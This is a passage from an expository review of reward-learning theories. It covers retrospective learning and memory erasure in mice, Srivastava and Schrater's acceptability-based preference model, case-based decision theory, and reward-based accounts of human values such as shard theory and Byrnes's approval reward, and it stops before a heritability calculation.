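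### Rewards that seem to erase a memory

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that animals don't need hidden contexts to keep an extinguished memory. They defend retrospective learning, in which animals look back from a reward to its possible causes. In their model, an animal stores how often the cue came before the reward, and uses this to work out how often the reward will follow the cue:

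P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

P(cue ← reward) is the proportion of rewards that the cue preceded. Suppose a mouse hears ten tones an hour, five are followed by sugar water, and it gets no other sugar. A tone preceded every reward, so this backward probability is 1. There are half as many rewards as tones, so the mouse expects sugar after a tone with a probability of 0.5.

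If the sugar stops, the rate of rewards falls to zero and the prediction falls with it, so the mouse stops licking when it hears the tone. But the mouse updates the backward probability only when it gets a reward, so that probability stays at 1 however many unrewarded tones the mouse hears. When the sugar returns, the mouse only has to notice that rewards are common again, and it quickly goes back to licking at the tone.

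The model therefore predicts that the way to erase the memory is to give the reward without the cue, because each such reward lowers the proportion of rewards that the cue preceded. Jeong and colleagues tested this with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time. They extinguished the mice's response to A in different ways, then played both tones without sugar until the mice stopped responding to B too. Finally, they restored the original rule and measured how quickly the mice began licking in anticipation of the sugar again.

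| Group | What happened while A was without sugar | Relearning of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone | Fast |
| 2 | A mixed with B, which still brought sugar half the time | Slow |
| 2, with dopamine suppressed after each reward | The same as for group 2 | Fast |
| 3 | A alone for five days, then several days of B alone, with sugar half the time | Slow |
| 4 | A alone, then sugar without any tone | Slow, and slow for B as well |

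Mice in group 1 relearned A within a few trials. Mice in group 2 took about as long as they had the first time, and 7 of the 19 never relearned it, whereas every mouse in group 1 did. Dopamine release in response to A followed the same pattern as licking. Groups 1, 2 and 3 all relearned B quickly, so the slow groups had no general difficulty learning.

The dopamine experiment links the effect to the rewards themselves. Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed B, and did not suppress them in trials with A. The mice still drank the sugar water, but they later relearned A quickly, as if they had not received the rewards after B.

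The main argument against latent causes comes from group 3. For five days these mice had the same experience as group 1, which should have led them to infer a new context and keep the memory of A intact in the old one. The rewards that followed B began more than two days after the response to A had disappeared, and A was absent when they were given. Jeong and colleagues argue that, under a latent-cause model, these rewards should not change the memory of A, yet the mice relearned A slowly.

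Results were similar with alcohol and with shocks. In rats that had learned cues for two rewards, sugar water and food pellets, the procedure affected only the cue for the reward they had received without its usual cue. Suppressing part of the orbitofrontal cortex just after each reward slowed relearning even in mice that had gone through ordinary extinction, perhaps because the region helps an animal notice that rewards have become common again.

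### What a defender of latent causes can reply

Latent-cause models fail in different ways. Redish's model correctly predicts the difference between groups 1 and 2. Rewarded trials with B resemble the original training, so the learner in group 2 concludes that it is still in the old context, and the omissions after A lower A's value there. The model's prediction for the dopamine experiment is wrong, but Jeong and colleagues accept that this may be due to the model's details and not its basic principle. The Bayesian models, including Gershman and colleagues', do not reproduce the results of groups 1 and 2. As the worked example showed, these models are less likely to infer a new cause when the surroundings stay the same.

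Group 3 is a more serious problem, but a defender can question whether the memory has to be safe once extinction is over. Gershman and colleagues give the example of someone who comes home to a flooded house. She first assumes it rained, then hears on the news that the day was hot and dry, and begins to suspect that firefighters sprayed the house. In their model, later evidence can similarly change what an animal believes caused earlier events.

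When sugar stops following tone A and nothing else happens, a mouse can reasonably infer that it is in a new situation with no sugar. If sugar then follows tone B as before, a new situation seems less likely, and the mouse may decide that only A has changed. It would then treat the omissions from the first five days as evidence that A no longer predicts sugar. The same reasoning might explain group 4, since sugar that arrives without a tone suggests that neither tone matters.

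The memory could also change without this reinterpretation. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), a later version of the theory, proposes that an animal can update an old memory whenever it infers that the memory's cause is active again. In group 3, the rewards after B might lead the mouse to infer that the original cause is active again, and over many trials with B alone, it would learn that A is no longer typical of that cause. When A returned, the mouse would be less likely to attribute it to the rewarding cause.

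These replies are plausible, but they are easier to give once the results are known. Jeong and colleagues' model predicted slow relearning in group 3, while their simulations of the latent-cause account predicted fast relearning. Defending the latent-cause account requires a single model that reproduces the results of every group, including the mice with suppressed dopamine, without separate settings for each.

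The claim that the memory was erased is also open to doubt. A mouse with no memory of A should learn about it as easily as it did the first time. All the mice in these groups had originally learned about A, but 7 of the 19 in group 2 never relearned it, which suggests they still knew something that held them back. They may have learned that A is uninformative, as in latent inhibition. Jeong and colleagues suggest that mice that have unlearned an association are more hesitant to act on it when it seems to return, but acknowledge that this isn't a core prediction of their theory.

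Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened the response to a cue more if they came without warning than if another cue preceded them. The simplest retrospective account predicts that both kinds of reward should weaken the response equally. Jeong and colleagues reply that animals partly generalise between cues for the same reward, so a reward after one cue gives some support to the other. They note that this fits group 2 being slower than group 1 to stop responding to A. Burwell and colleagues found that removing the dip in dopamine when an expected reward is missing makes extinction faster, which favours Jeong and colleagues' theory. If the dip were the error that lowers a cue's value, or that prompts a learner to create a new state, removing it should make extinction slower.

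This dispute is about whether a change in outcomes alone can make an animal infer a new context, so it has limited bearing on the claim that preferences depend on context. The retrospective model still stores a separate memory for each physical context, so it allows an animal to fear a tone in one chamber but not in another. Jeong and colleagues also accept that animals have to infer which physical context they are in. They regard a physical context as a collection of neutral cues, and suggest that a change in those cues, or even in the time between them, can make an animal infer a new context.

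They also report preliminary data in which recreational cocaine users who took the drug in a hospital for research later reported using less of it over the following year. They suggest that taking cocaine away from the usual cues weakened its link with those cues. But if people store a separate memory for each physical context, taking cocaine in a hospital should not change the memory of taking it at a party. For the explanation to work, people must treat the hospital and the party as the same context in some respect, and a theory of retrospective learning would have to explain how they decide that.

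## Learning preferences from past choices without a value signal

A learner that has worked out which context it is in still needs to remember something about each option there. In the models described so far, it remembers a value built up from rewards. Srivastava and Schrater propose that it could remember only which options it met in each context and which of them were acceptable. They designed this model to avoid explaining preferences by a value that the options already have, which would be circular.

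Calling an option "acceptable" is a weaker claim than calling it "best". A person may take an option because it was nearest or because a friend asked her to, and the model records only that she took it. Each memory consists of a context, the options present, and a yes or no for each option.

### Three probabilities and a formula

From these memories the learner estimates three probabilities:

p(r | x, c): the probability that option x is acceptable in context c

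p(x | c): the probability of meeting x in context c

p(c | o): the probability that context c applies, given o, the options it now sees

The desirability of x is its average acceptability across contexts, weighted by the other two probabilities:

R(x) = Σ p(r | x, c) p(x | c) p(c | o) / Σ p(x | c) p(c | o)

Both sums run over all the contexts the learner knows. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the option with the highest desirability.

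Suppose a woman has the following history with wine:

| | Breakfast | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that wine is acceptable | 0 | 0.9 |
| Probability of meeting wine | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the present scene suggests breakfast with a probability of 0.8, then:

R(wine) = (0 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

If it suggests dinner with a probability of 0.8, the result is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86.

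The desirability is 0.5 because seeing the wine makes her less sure that it is breakfast. Wine is five times as common at dinner, so seeing it raises the probability of dinner from 0.2 to 0.1 / 0.18, or about 0.56, and 0.56 × 0.9 is 0.5. Without this update, averaging acceptability over the two contexts would give only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, since she never accepts wine at breakfast.

This reasoning works if the original 0.8 came from other clues, such as cereal on the table. But Srivastava and Schrater calculate p(c | o) from the whole set of options, including x, so they seem to count the wine twice.

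### Preferences that reverse with the menu

The options are clues to the context, so adding one can change which of the others the learner prefers. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who picks salmon when the menu offers salmon and steak. When the waiter mentions that there are also frog legs, the diner switches to steak, because a restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef, who is less likely to burn the steak.

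The diner has violated the weak axiom of revealed preference. According to this axiom, someone who picks salmon when she could have had steak should not pick steak when she could have had salmon. No fixed pair of utilities for salmon and steak can produce both choices.

In Srivastava and Schrater's version, salmon is acceptable with a probability of 0.7 in cheap restaurants and 0.3 in good ones, and the probabilities for steak are reversed. The short menu suggests a cheap restaurant, so the diner prefers salmon, 0.7 to 0.3. If the frog legs raise the probability of a good restaurant to 0.75, the probability that salmon is acceptable falls to 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the probability for steak rises to 0.6. The diner switches to steak whenever a good restaurant seems more likely than a cheap one.

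The model can also produce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option helps the option it resembles. Suppose a shopper likes phones X and Y equally, and the shop adds phone Z, which is like X but worse. X was acceptable in half of her memories of choosing between X and Y, and in 90 percent of her memories of choosing between X and Z. If both sets of memories are equally relevant, X's desirability is their average, 0.7. Y appears only in the first set, so its desirability stays at 0.5.

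This calculation relies on a history of choosing X over Z, but shoppers may be seeing all three phones for the first time. Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge that their explanation depends mostly on their assumptions about earlier experience, and describe the theory as "a formal container" for evidence about preferences.

An experiment by Vlaev and colleagues fits the model more directly, because its participants had the relevant experience. They could pay to avoid electric shocks of different strengths, and they paid much more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks in the series were weak than when they were strong. A learner that remembers only what was acceptable would behave similarly, because the medium shock is the one to avoid among weak shocks but is acceptable among strong ones. Range adaptation could also explain this result.

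Srivastava and Schrater suggest a way to distinguish their theory from the view that each option has a stable value, which people discover as they see more options. On that view, someone whose preference has reversed should keep the new preference. On theirs, she should return to the old one when she sees the original two options again. They cite evidence that researchers can produce such reversals repeatedly. But the diner is a poor example of this prediction. If the frog legs sell out, he still knows that the chef is good, so he should still order steak.

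### When the result is an ordinary ranking

Economists can describe many choices well with a single ranking of options, so a theory of learned preferences should explain when a single ranking is enough. Srivastava and Schrater give three conditions under which desirability should produce such a ranking. First, if someone prefers x to y in one context, she prefers x to y in every context that contains both. Second, her preferences are transitive across contexts, so if she prefers x to y in one context and y to z in another, she prefers x to z. Third, for any two options, the number of contexts containing only the first equals the number containing only the second.

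The first two conditions resemble the usual assumptions of economics. The third is about experience, and it holds automatically if every option is always available, as many economic models assume, or if an experiment shows people all the options equally often. Srivastava and Schrater argue that economists therefore tend to study situations where their assumptions about preferences work best. Someone on a low income may seldom see luxury goods, so the third condition is less likely to hold for her choices outside the laboratory.

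Equal exposure may not be enough, however. Suppose a child always prefers milkshake to juice, juice to milk, and milk to water. She has made six choices:

| Drinks on offer | Number of times | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Juice and milk | 1 | Juice |
| Juice and milkshake | 2 | Milkshake |
| Milk and water | 2 | Milk |
| Milkshake and water | 1 | Milkshake |

Each drink appeared three times, so all three conditions hold if each choice counts as a context. But she chose juice on one of its three appearances and milk on two of its three. If every memory has equal weight, the formula ranks milk above juice, although she chose juice the only time both were available. The model gives more weight to past menus that resemble the current one. When she next has to choose between juice and milk, it ranks juice higher if the memory of that same choice counts more than twice as much as each of the others.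 A learner that counts acceptances therefore also needs to consider which alternatives were available each time.

### Case-based decision theory

Srivastava and Schrater present their model as an extension of case-based decision theory. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that people facing uncertainty choose actions that turned out well in similar situations. Their later book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, gives the example of a couple hiring a nanny. The couple cannot list everything that might go wrong, let alone assign each possibility a probability. Instead, they read references from other families and give more weight to those from families like their own.

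A case consists of a problem q, an action a and a result r. Faced with a new problem p, the person scores each action by adding up the utilities of its past results, weighted by how similar each past problem is to the present one:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

The zero point of utility is the person's aspiration level, the result she regards as neither good nor bad. Suppose she has chosen one action ten times, with a payoff of 1 each time, and another action twice, with a payoff of 4 each time, all in situations equally similar to the current one. If her aspiration level is 0, the first action's payoffs add up to 10 and the second's to 8, so she prefers the first. If her aspiration level rises to 2, each payoff of 1 counts as −1 and each payoff of 4 as +2. The totals are then −10 and 4, so she prefers the second.

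An untried action scores 0, so someone whose first choice exceeds her aspiration level may stick with it and never discover that another is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, extended the formula to count the results of similar actions too. A house buyer can then judge a house she has never lived in by her experience of another in the same neighbourhood. Srivastava and Schrater's formula gives no result for an option the learner has never met, because both sums are zero. In an earlier version of the model, *Rational inference of relative preferences* (2012), they suggest describing options by their attributes so that preferences can transfer to new ones.

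Gilboa and Schmeidler also discuss a version that divides the score by the total similarity. If utility is 1 for an acceptable result and 0 for an unacceptable one, this version has almost the same form as the desirability formula. Srivastava and Schrater emphasise that their model differs by including the base rate of each context, meaning how common it is. If a scene looks equally like breakfast and dinner, but the learner has encountered four breakfasts for every dinner, the probability of breakfast is 0.8.

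Case-based decision theory also gives common situations more influence, because it adds up individual memories and common situations contribute more of them. The two theories differ more clearly in how they treat rejected options. In the basic case-based theory, a drink that someone could have chosen but didn't adds no case to memory, whereas in Srivastava and Schrater's model, being passed over counts against the drink.

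An experiment by Egan and colleagues gives some support to the second approach. They found three colours that each subject liked equally, using stickers for children and M&Ms for capuchin monkeys. After choosing between two of the colours, both children and monkeys tended to prefer the third to the one they had rejected. If a monkey had accepted red on five of ten occasions, one more rejection would lower red's acceptability from 0.50 to about 0.45, while the third colour would stay at 0.50. But a monkey that had liked red slightly less from the start would also have been more likely to reject it both times.

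Srivastava and Schrater claim that case-based decision theory cannot explain reversals like the diner's. That seems too strong, because in this theory people compare whole problems, and the menu can be part of the problem. The diner may find the menu with frog legs more similar to the menus of good restaurants where he enjoyed steak. But a theory this flexible can fit almost any choice. *Colour Coded Decisions* points out that the theory does not specify how people judge similarity, which makes its predictions hard to test.

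*Making case-based decision theory directly observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure the theory's components from people's decisions without assuming a formula for them. In two experiments on property investments, the theory's predictions held except for one violation of the assumption that cases in memory contribute separately. Srivastava and Schrater define similarity more exactly, as the number of options two menus share. This makes their model easier to test, but it also means that two Italian restaurants with no dish in common are no more alike than a restaurant and a shoe shop.

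Both theories also require people to remember a lot. Someone choosing her route to work for the 2,000th time would have to consult 1,999 earlier choices, so familiar decisions should take more effort than new ones, but they take less. Srivastava and Schrater suggest that people recall only a small part of their experience when they choose.

### Adding amounts of money

Srivastava, Vul and Schrater acknowledge in *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation* (2014) that the original model, whose learner remembers only yes or no, treats a 10 percent chance of $20 and a 10 percent chance of $20,000 as equally good alternatives to a certain $1. They therefore extend the model to let the learner use the numbers attached to money. The value of an amount becomes the proportion of the amounts a person has encountered that are no larger than it. If 60 percent of them were $20 or less and 99 percent were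 $2,000 or less, then $20 has a value of 0.60 and $2,000 a value of 0.99. She values $2,000 less than twice as much as $20 because she seldom encounters large sums.

Srivastava and colleagues compared this model with 35 experiments in which people chose between a gamble and a safe payment. Its predictions were within one standard deviation of the results in 34 of them. However, they had fitted the assumed distribution of amounts and the rate of random choices to data. They also added a standard formula for how people distort probabilities, because the original model cannot explain that distortion.

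More importantly, they assume that people prefer larger amounts of money to smaller ones. They justify this by the rules of legal tender and note that an infant might prefer a $1 bill to a $100 bill because of the picture. An adult has learned to prefer the $100 bill, presumably because it buys more of what she wants, but the model does not explain why she wants those things. The model also relies on amounts being given as numbers, whereas an animal that prefers a sweeter solution must judge sweetness with its own senses.

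### Where acceptability comes from

The main objection to the model is that it does not explain what first makes an option acceptable. If choosing an option is enough to make it acceptable, a child who picks up a cup of scalding tea has one more memory in its favour and should be more likely to pick it up again. She could acquire preferences without any value signal, but they would depend on accidents, and she would have no reason to learn from the burn.

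Suppose instead that an option is acceptable only if it turned out well. The child would then learn to avoid the tea, but she would need a signal that the burn was bad. The model therefore requires valence, but it still doesn't need stored amounts of value, because the signal doesn't have to include how bad the burn was.

Srivastava and Schrater seem to accept this. In the 2015 paper, they say that even infants recognise noxious stimuli, but that people otherwise learn what is acceptable from their parents and later from the routines of daily life. In the 2012 paper, they assume a process that evaluates how well options serve bodily needs, survival and reproduction, but leave it out of the mathematics because "we simply don't know enough". Their model therefore covers only what happens after innate reward has shaped preferences.

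Social signals raise the same question. A parent's frown can make an option unacceptable to a child only if the child dislikes frowns innately or has learned to dislike them because of what follows them. Imitative incentive learning might let the child adopt other people's goals without being rewarded, but the evidence for it is weak, and the child would still need some tendency to copy people.

Past choices can also be misleading because, as Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge, people sometimes choose against their own preferences under social pressure. Their model treats such a choice like any other, so it makes the person more likely to choose the same thing again. That may be how some people come to like what others first pushed them into. But someone who has given in to her family every year about where to spend the holidays may still dislike the place, and it would be impossible to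 tell this from her choices alone.

### Whether a learner can do without amounts

Srivastava and colleagues cite evidence that the brain does not store a fixed value for each option. When monkeys were offered two juices at a time, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to a juice according to whether the monkey preferred it to the other one. Plassmann and colleagues gave people wine with false price labels. People rated a wine as more pleasant when its label showed a higher price, and part of their orbitofrontal cortex became more active.

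These results are good evidence that value depends on context, but they don't rule out that the brain represents amounts of value. People in the wine experiment gave graded ratings, and their brain activity rose with their pleasure, as we would expect if the price changed the size of a value signal.

The best behavioural evidence for counting comes from gambling tasks in which people often prefer options that win frequently to options with a higher average payoff. But people in these tasks still have to tell wins from losses. In *When is more better?*, Hsee, Xiao and Rottenstreich argue that people become less sensitive to amounts when they judge by feeling, when an amount is hard to evaluate on its own, or when they see options separately. Whether people ignore amounts may therefore depend on the conditions.

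Other evidence is hard to explain with yes-or-no memories. The starlings that learned about symbols one at a time preferred a 5-second wait for food to a 10-second wait, even when each had been the better option in its own context. Monkeys also weigh the size of a reward against its risk. Counting past acceptances could produce some of these preferences if the animal's standard for accepting an option varied. For example, a bird that accepted either wait when hungry but only the shorter one when well fed would accept the shorter wait more often. But to apply such a standard, the bird would still need to be sensitive to how long each wait was.

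The rats that suddenly wanted salt are a problem even for a model with a variable standard. The salt lever had only brought them a taste they disliked, so its acceptability was 0 in every context they knew. Its desirability, a weighted average of those acceptabilities, was therefore also 0, yet the rats approached the lever. Srivastava and Schrater could treat sodium deficiency as a new context, but the rats had no history of choices in that context, so the model still would not predict that they would approach the lever.

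## Theories of human values built on reward learning

Suppose Nora gets home from a market and finds that a stallholder gave her £20 too much change. Nobody saw the mistake and he will never trace it to her, but she cycles back and returns the money. In everyday language, honesty is one of Nora's values, meaning one of the general things she cares about. In reward learning, "value" instead means a learned estimate of reward.

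Reward learning can easily explain why people are honest when others are watching, because honesty earns trust and lies lead to arguments. It is harder to explain why Nora doesn't keep the money when she is alone. Dishonesty that nobody discovers usually has no bad consequences, so a learner that treated "watched" and "alone" as different contexts should learn to keep the money when alone. Four attempts to derive human values from reward explain cases like hers in different ways. They are by Kaj Sotala, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, by Steven Byrnes, and by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

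### Sotala: concepts that carry feeling

A learner needs to recognise which situations are alike. If one situation brings a reward and four others each lead to it in one step, it helps to have a single concept that covers those four. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts of this kind, which abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards. On this account, people come to value the concept and the situations it covers for their own sake, and the brain stores at least part of this learned value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that accompanies a concept.

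As evidence that learners form such concepts, Sotala cites a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented some screens with similar values as close together even though they looked different, and separated screens that looked alike but had different values. There is also evidence that affect influences what people do. High-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours, and American adults' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. These are correlations, so the behaviour or opinion may have caused some of the feelings.

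Like learned value, affect also changes with context and spreads from one thing to another. A familiar route may feel threatening to someone walking it alone at night. Someone who turns down zoo trips for fear of snakes may become anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest one.

For Nora, the concept of honesty covers the times she owned up to her parents and the times friends trusted her with secrets. It also covers the £20, so the good feeling extends to that case. Culture may explain why she groups situations with and without an audience, although she could have separated them. Sotala describes temples in Orissa, India, where foreigners and dogs can go near the entrance, bathed worshippers can enter the courtyard and only the Brahmin priest can enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up with such rules may acquire a concept of purity that later makes the idea of sacredness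 seem obvious. Similarly, a child whose parents say "don't lie", and never "don't lie when someone might find out", may learn a concept of honesty that applies with or without an audience. This is close to Aronowitz's view that people's values lie partly in how they divide up possibilities.

Sotala separates values that survive the loss of their original reward from values that don't. This resembles the distinction between acquired ends and means, but Sotala does not explain why honesty would belong to one group rather than the other. Sotala also acknowledges that the account is too vague to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against values they endorse. The account would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas, favouring whatever does the most good overall. That finding suggests a test. If someone's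 feelings about honesty faded and she still went out of her way to return money, her value would have to be more than a concept with a feeling attached.

### Shard theory: influences that a situation activates

In Pope and Turner's shard theory (2022), a value is an influence on decisions, called a shard, that is active only in some situations. The theory assumes that genes supply only crude rewards such as sweetness, because they cannot refer directly to ideas that each brain has to learn for itself. Reward strengthens the thoughts and impulses that led to it, so they are more likely to occur in similar situations. A child who happens to drink some juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. Once she knows more about the world, the same influence favours any plan that she expects to lead to juice, such as going to the kitchen. According to the theory, she now wants the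 juice itself rather than the reward that caused her to want it.

The main argument for this view is that genes need to specify only a general learning process and some biases in it, because people then develop their values through experience. The theory also explains why many people would refuse a device that directly stimulated their brain's reward system. They would judge the device by what they care about now, such as their friends and work, which it would not provide.

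Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans. They give no formula, but a simple version would multiply each shard's strength by how active it is and add the results. Suppose Nora's honesty counts for 4 in favour of going back, and her dislike of cycling in the rain counts for 3 against. If remembering the stallholder's face fully activates her honesty, the total is 4 − 3 = +1 and she goes. If a supermarket's self-checkout machine made the same mistake and her honesty was only half active, the total would be 2 − 3 = −1 and she would keep the money. Many people seem to be more honest with a person than with a large company, which fits the idea that preferences depend on context.

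On this account, Nora returns the £20 because being alone with someone else's money resembles the situations in which honesty brought rewards. Because she rarely keeps money that isn't hers, she has little chance to learn that keeping it would have no consequences.

One reader compared shards to regions in the brain of the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Each region promotes one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and the striatum selects the behaviour promoted most strongly. This makes competition between influences biologically plausible, but a lamprey's choice about whether to flee is very different from a person's decision about whether to be honest.

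Critics object that the correct parts of shard theory were already known from other research and that the theory needs a mathematical form. Nobody has specified which neurons make up a shard or whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Without these details, people can too easily explain any behaviour afterwards by inventing a shard for it. A value that appeared without any history of reward would count against the theory. The sodium-deficient rats are close to such a case, because they approached the salt lever although they had never been rewarded for approaching it. Shard theory can explain their behaviour only if innate circuits can change a shard's influence directly, as well as through reward.

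### Byrnes: the valence of thoughts and the reward of approval

In the introduction to the *Valence series*, Byrnes attaches value to thoughts. He uses "valence" more narrowly than usual, to mean a brain signal that determines whether the current thought continues. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and any movement that is part of it will probably happen. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a random new direction.

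An action has no valence of its own. Going to the gym is appealing when someone thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and unappealing when she thinks of the noise, the cold and the smell. An unpleasant action can also be part of an appealing thought, such as climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater.

Part of the signal is innate. Pain makes it negative, and eating when hungry makes it positive. The rest is a learned forecast, so the thought of walking to a shop for sweets can appeal before there is anything to taste. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) places the learning mainly in regions such as the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and the innate signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate signals correct wrong forecasts, much as reward corrects an estimate under the temporal-difference rule.

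Honesty brings no direct sensory reward, as sweet food does, so Byrnes's theory needs an innate signal that responds to other people. *Social drives 1* proposes four social rewards, which Byrnes calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Approval reward, the subject of Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025), matters most here. It is the pleasure people feel when friends, or people they admire, seem to have good feelings about them or what they are doing, and the displeasure they feel when the reaction seems bad. The reaction has to come from someone who matters to them, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

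Imagining the reaction also gives a small reward. Byrnes suspects that some people turn their attention to how others see them 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and that this is the source of pride. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer likewise calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that make others value them. Andrea Estrada reported on his 2018 study of pride for the University of California, Santa Barbara.

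Nora can therefore feel proud as she cycles back, even though she knows her friends will never find out, because part of her mind is picturing how they would react. Byrnes points out that, similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may be anxious even if she is certain it can't escape.

Byrnes claims only that this effect exists in the short term, and allows that it may be very small. The temporal-difference rule suggests how it could last. If Nora got no reward for being honest when alone, the learned value of that honesty would shrink towards 0. If the imagined approval gives a reward of 0.1 each time, the value settles at 0.1 instead. This requires the imagined approval to stay rewarding, which it presumably does because Nora's friends keep praising honesty on other occasions.

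A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval reward explains why people follow norms but not why they first began to punish others for breaking them. Before punishment was common, nobody would have seen anger at a liar as a sign that someone values honesty, so it would not have earned approval. Byrnes replied with a two-step theory. First, people get angry with those who make their lives worse, as when a girl who wants pizza gets angry at her sister for arguing for sushi. Second, once everyone has noticed that people get angry about things they dislike, anger at a liar shows that someone values honesty, and people who admire honesty will approve of it. Byrnes admits to not having worked out the mechanism behind the first step.

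These ideas have changed quickly. An earlier essay in the *Valence series* proposed a separate innate drive to feel liked or admired. In June 2026 Byrnes added a notice that little of that essay was still worth reading, and directed readers to the work on social rewards. That work explains status-seeking, norm-following and the wish for admiration by the same circuit. This explanation is simpler but has little direct evidence. Researchers have not yet found the neurons that Byrnes thinks distinguish friends from enemies.

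Byrnes attributes sociopathy to low physiological arousal, which would weaken approval reward while leaving hunger and most other drives intact. Sociopathy may therefore offer a test of Byrnes's account. If people who were indifferent to approval cared about honesty in private as much as others do, that would count against it. Byrnes added in a May 2026 note that weak approval reward might also explain why some sociopaths seem to lack a stable sense of self.

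People who hold on to values that everyone around them despises also seem to contradict the account. Byrnes replies that such people usually admire someone else, perhaps a historical figure or a film character, or have come to admire the idea of being authentic. This is often true, but if any admired figure counts, even a fictional one, it is hard to think of a person who could prove the account wrong.

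### Wentworth and Lorell: reward as evidence

People often talk as if they could be mistaken about their own values. Someone may say that she thought she wanted a certain career, but now realises she was only doing what others expected. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such talk seriously. They argue that people have beliefs about their values and revise these beliefs as they revise others. Since people cannot learn what to value from facts about the outside world, Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward provides the evidence.

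Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man enjoys his first mouthful and concludes that escamoles are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises it again without any new reward, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he realizes that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence about his values than he had thought, so he partly reverses the reduction it caused.

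Statisticians call that last step explaining away: finding one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. Suppose Nora feels guilty when she considers keeping the £20. She might value honesty, or she might have a general fear of getting into trouble, and she thinks either would be enough to cause the guilt. If the two are independent and each has a prior probability of 0.5, her guilt raises the probability that she values honesty to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If she then remembers that she also feels guilty when she passes a police officer, despite having done nothing wrong, she may become certain that she has the general fear. The probability that she values honesty then returns to 0.5, because the fear alone would have caused the guilt.

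In this account, the absence of an audience instead helps Nora learn what she values. When she is honest in public and feels good, she can't tell whether she values honesty or praise. If she also feels good about being honest when she is alone, praise can't explain the feeling, so it is better evidence that she values honesty itself.

Critics asked whether beliefs about values refer to anything. Wentworth and Lorell reply in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that values are like a fictional character. People can learn about Harry Potter and make correct predictions about him, although they encounter him only through books and films. Similarly, people encounter their values only through the reward signals in their brains.

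This leaves some questions unanswered. Someone who loves singing may find it meaningless while she is ill. She could conclude that illness is interfering with her reward signals, or that she values singing only when she is well, and no further reward will show which is right. In the notation V(x, c), she has to decide whether her health is part of the context or a source of error. Wentworth accepts that some of this uncertainty may remain however much evidence a person has, but argues that the idea of values can still be useful for prediction. People also say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, which describes a change in their values rather than the discovery of a mistake.

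On Wentworth and Lorell's account, people who learn that a pill caused their guilt should become less confident that they value honesty, because the pill explains the guilt away. It would count against the account if they didn't. It would also be a problem if people changed their beliefs about their values but behaved as before, since the account would then explain self-knowledge better than preference. If nothing lies behind the reward signals, it is also hard to see why reward should count only as evidence of values and not as one of their sources.

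### What a lapse would change

The four accounts would be easier to tell apart if Nora behaved dishonestly. Suppose she takes a job handling cash, keeps £20 one evening and, to her surprise, feels no guilt. Under shard theory, the money strengthens her tendency to take cash in that workplace and leaves her honesty elsewhere mostly unchanged. In Sotala's account, her good feeling about honesty could weaken generally, unless she starts to treat the workplace as a separate kind of situation.

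Suppose a woman who thinks she values honesty steals something one evening and feels no guilt. On Byrnes's account, what happens next depends on the people she admires. If her friends admire honesty, imagining their reaction should keep drawing her back to it. If she admires her new colleagues and they boast about what they have taken, she may start to feel proud of stealing. For Wentworth and Lorell, the missing guilt is evidence that she never valued honesty as much as she thought. She should then expect to care less about honesty everywhere, unless something else explains the lack of guilt, such as exhaustion. Measuring people's honesty in several settings before and after a lapse could help distinguish the accounts, although the differences might be small after a single evening.

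### The objection from behaviour genetics

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects in *The heritability of human values* that shard theory gives experience too large a role. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences, and researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal ones. Many values, including political attitudes, are partly heritable, and heritability often increases with age. If values came from each person's history of rewards, one might expect heritability to fall with age as differences in experience accumulate.

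The usual reply is that genes can affect values without encoding them, by changing how rewarding something is or how fast a person learns. If Nora gets more pleasure from approval than her brother does, and their parents praise them equally for honesty, she will learn to value honesty more than he does.

Byrnes has a further explanation for the increase with age. People keep trying different behaviors well into adulthood. Introverts sometimes go to parties and kind people are sometimes mean, and they repeat whatever they find appealing. Over time they drift towards what suits their disposition. Childhood experiences can still be among the causes, because a person's disposition influences which experiences she has and how she reacts to them. Byrnes thinks that someone prone to social trauma would probably have found something else traumatic in a different family.

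A simple calculation shows that drift can have this effect. Suppose that each child starts with a value for some activity that depends only on her family, and that each experience then moves this value towards how rewarding she finds the activity, which depends only on her genes. If families and genes vary equally and independently, heritability rises as the family's influence fades:

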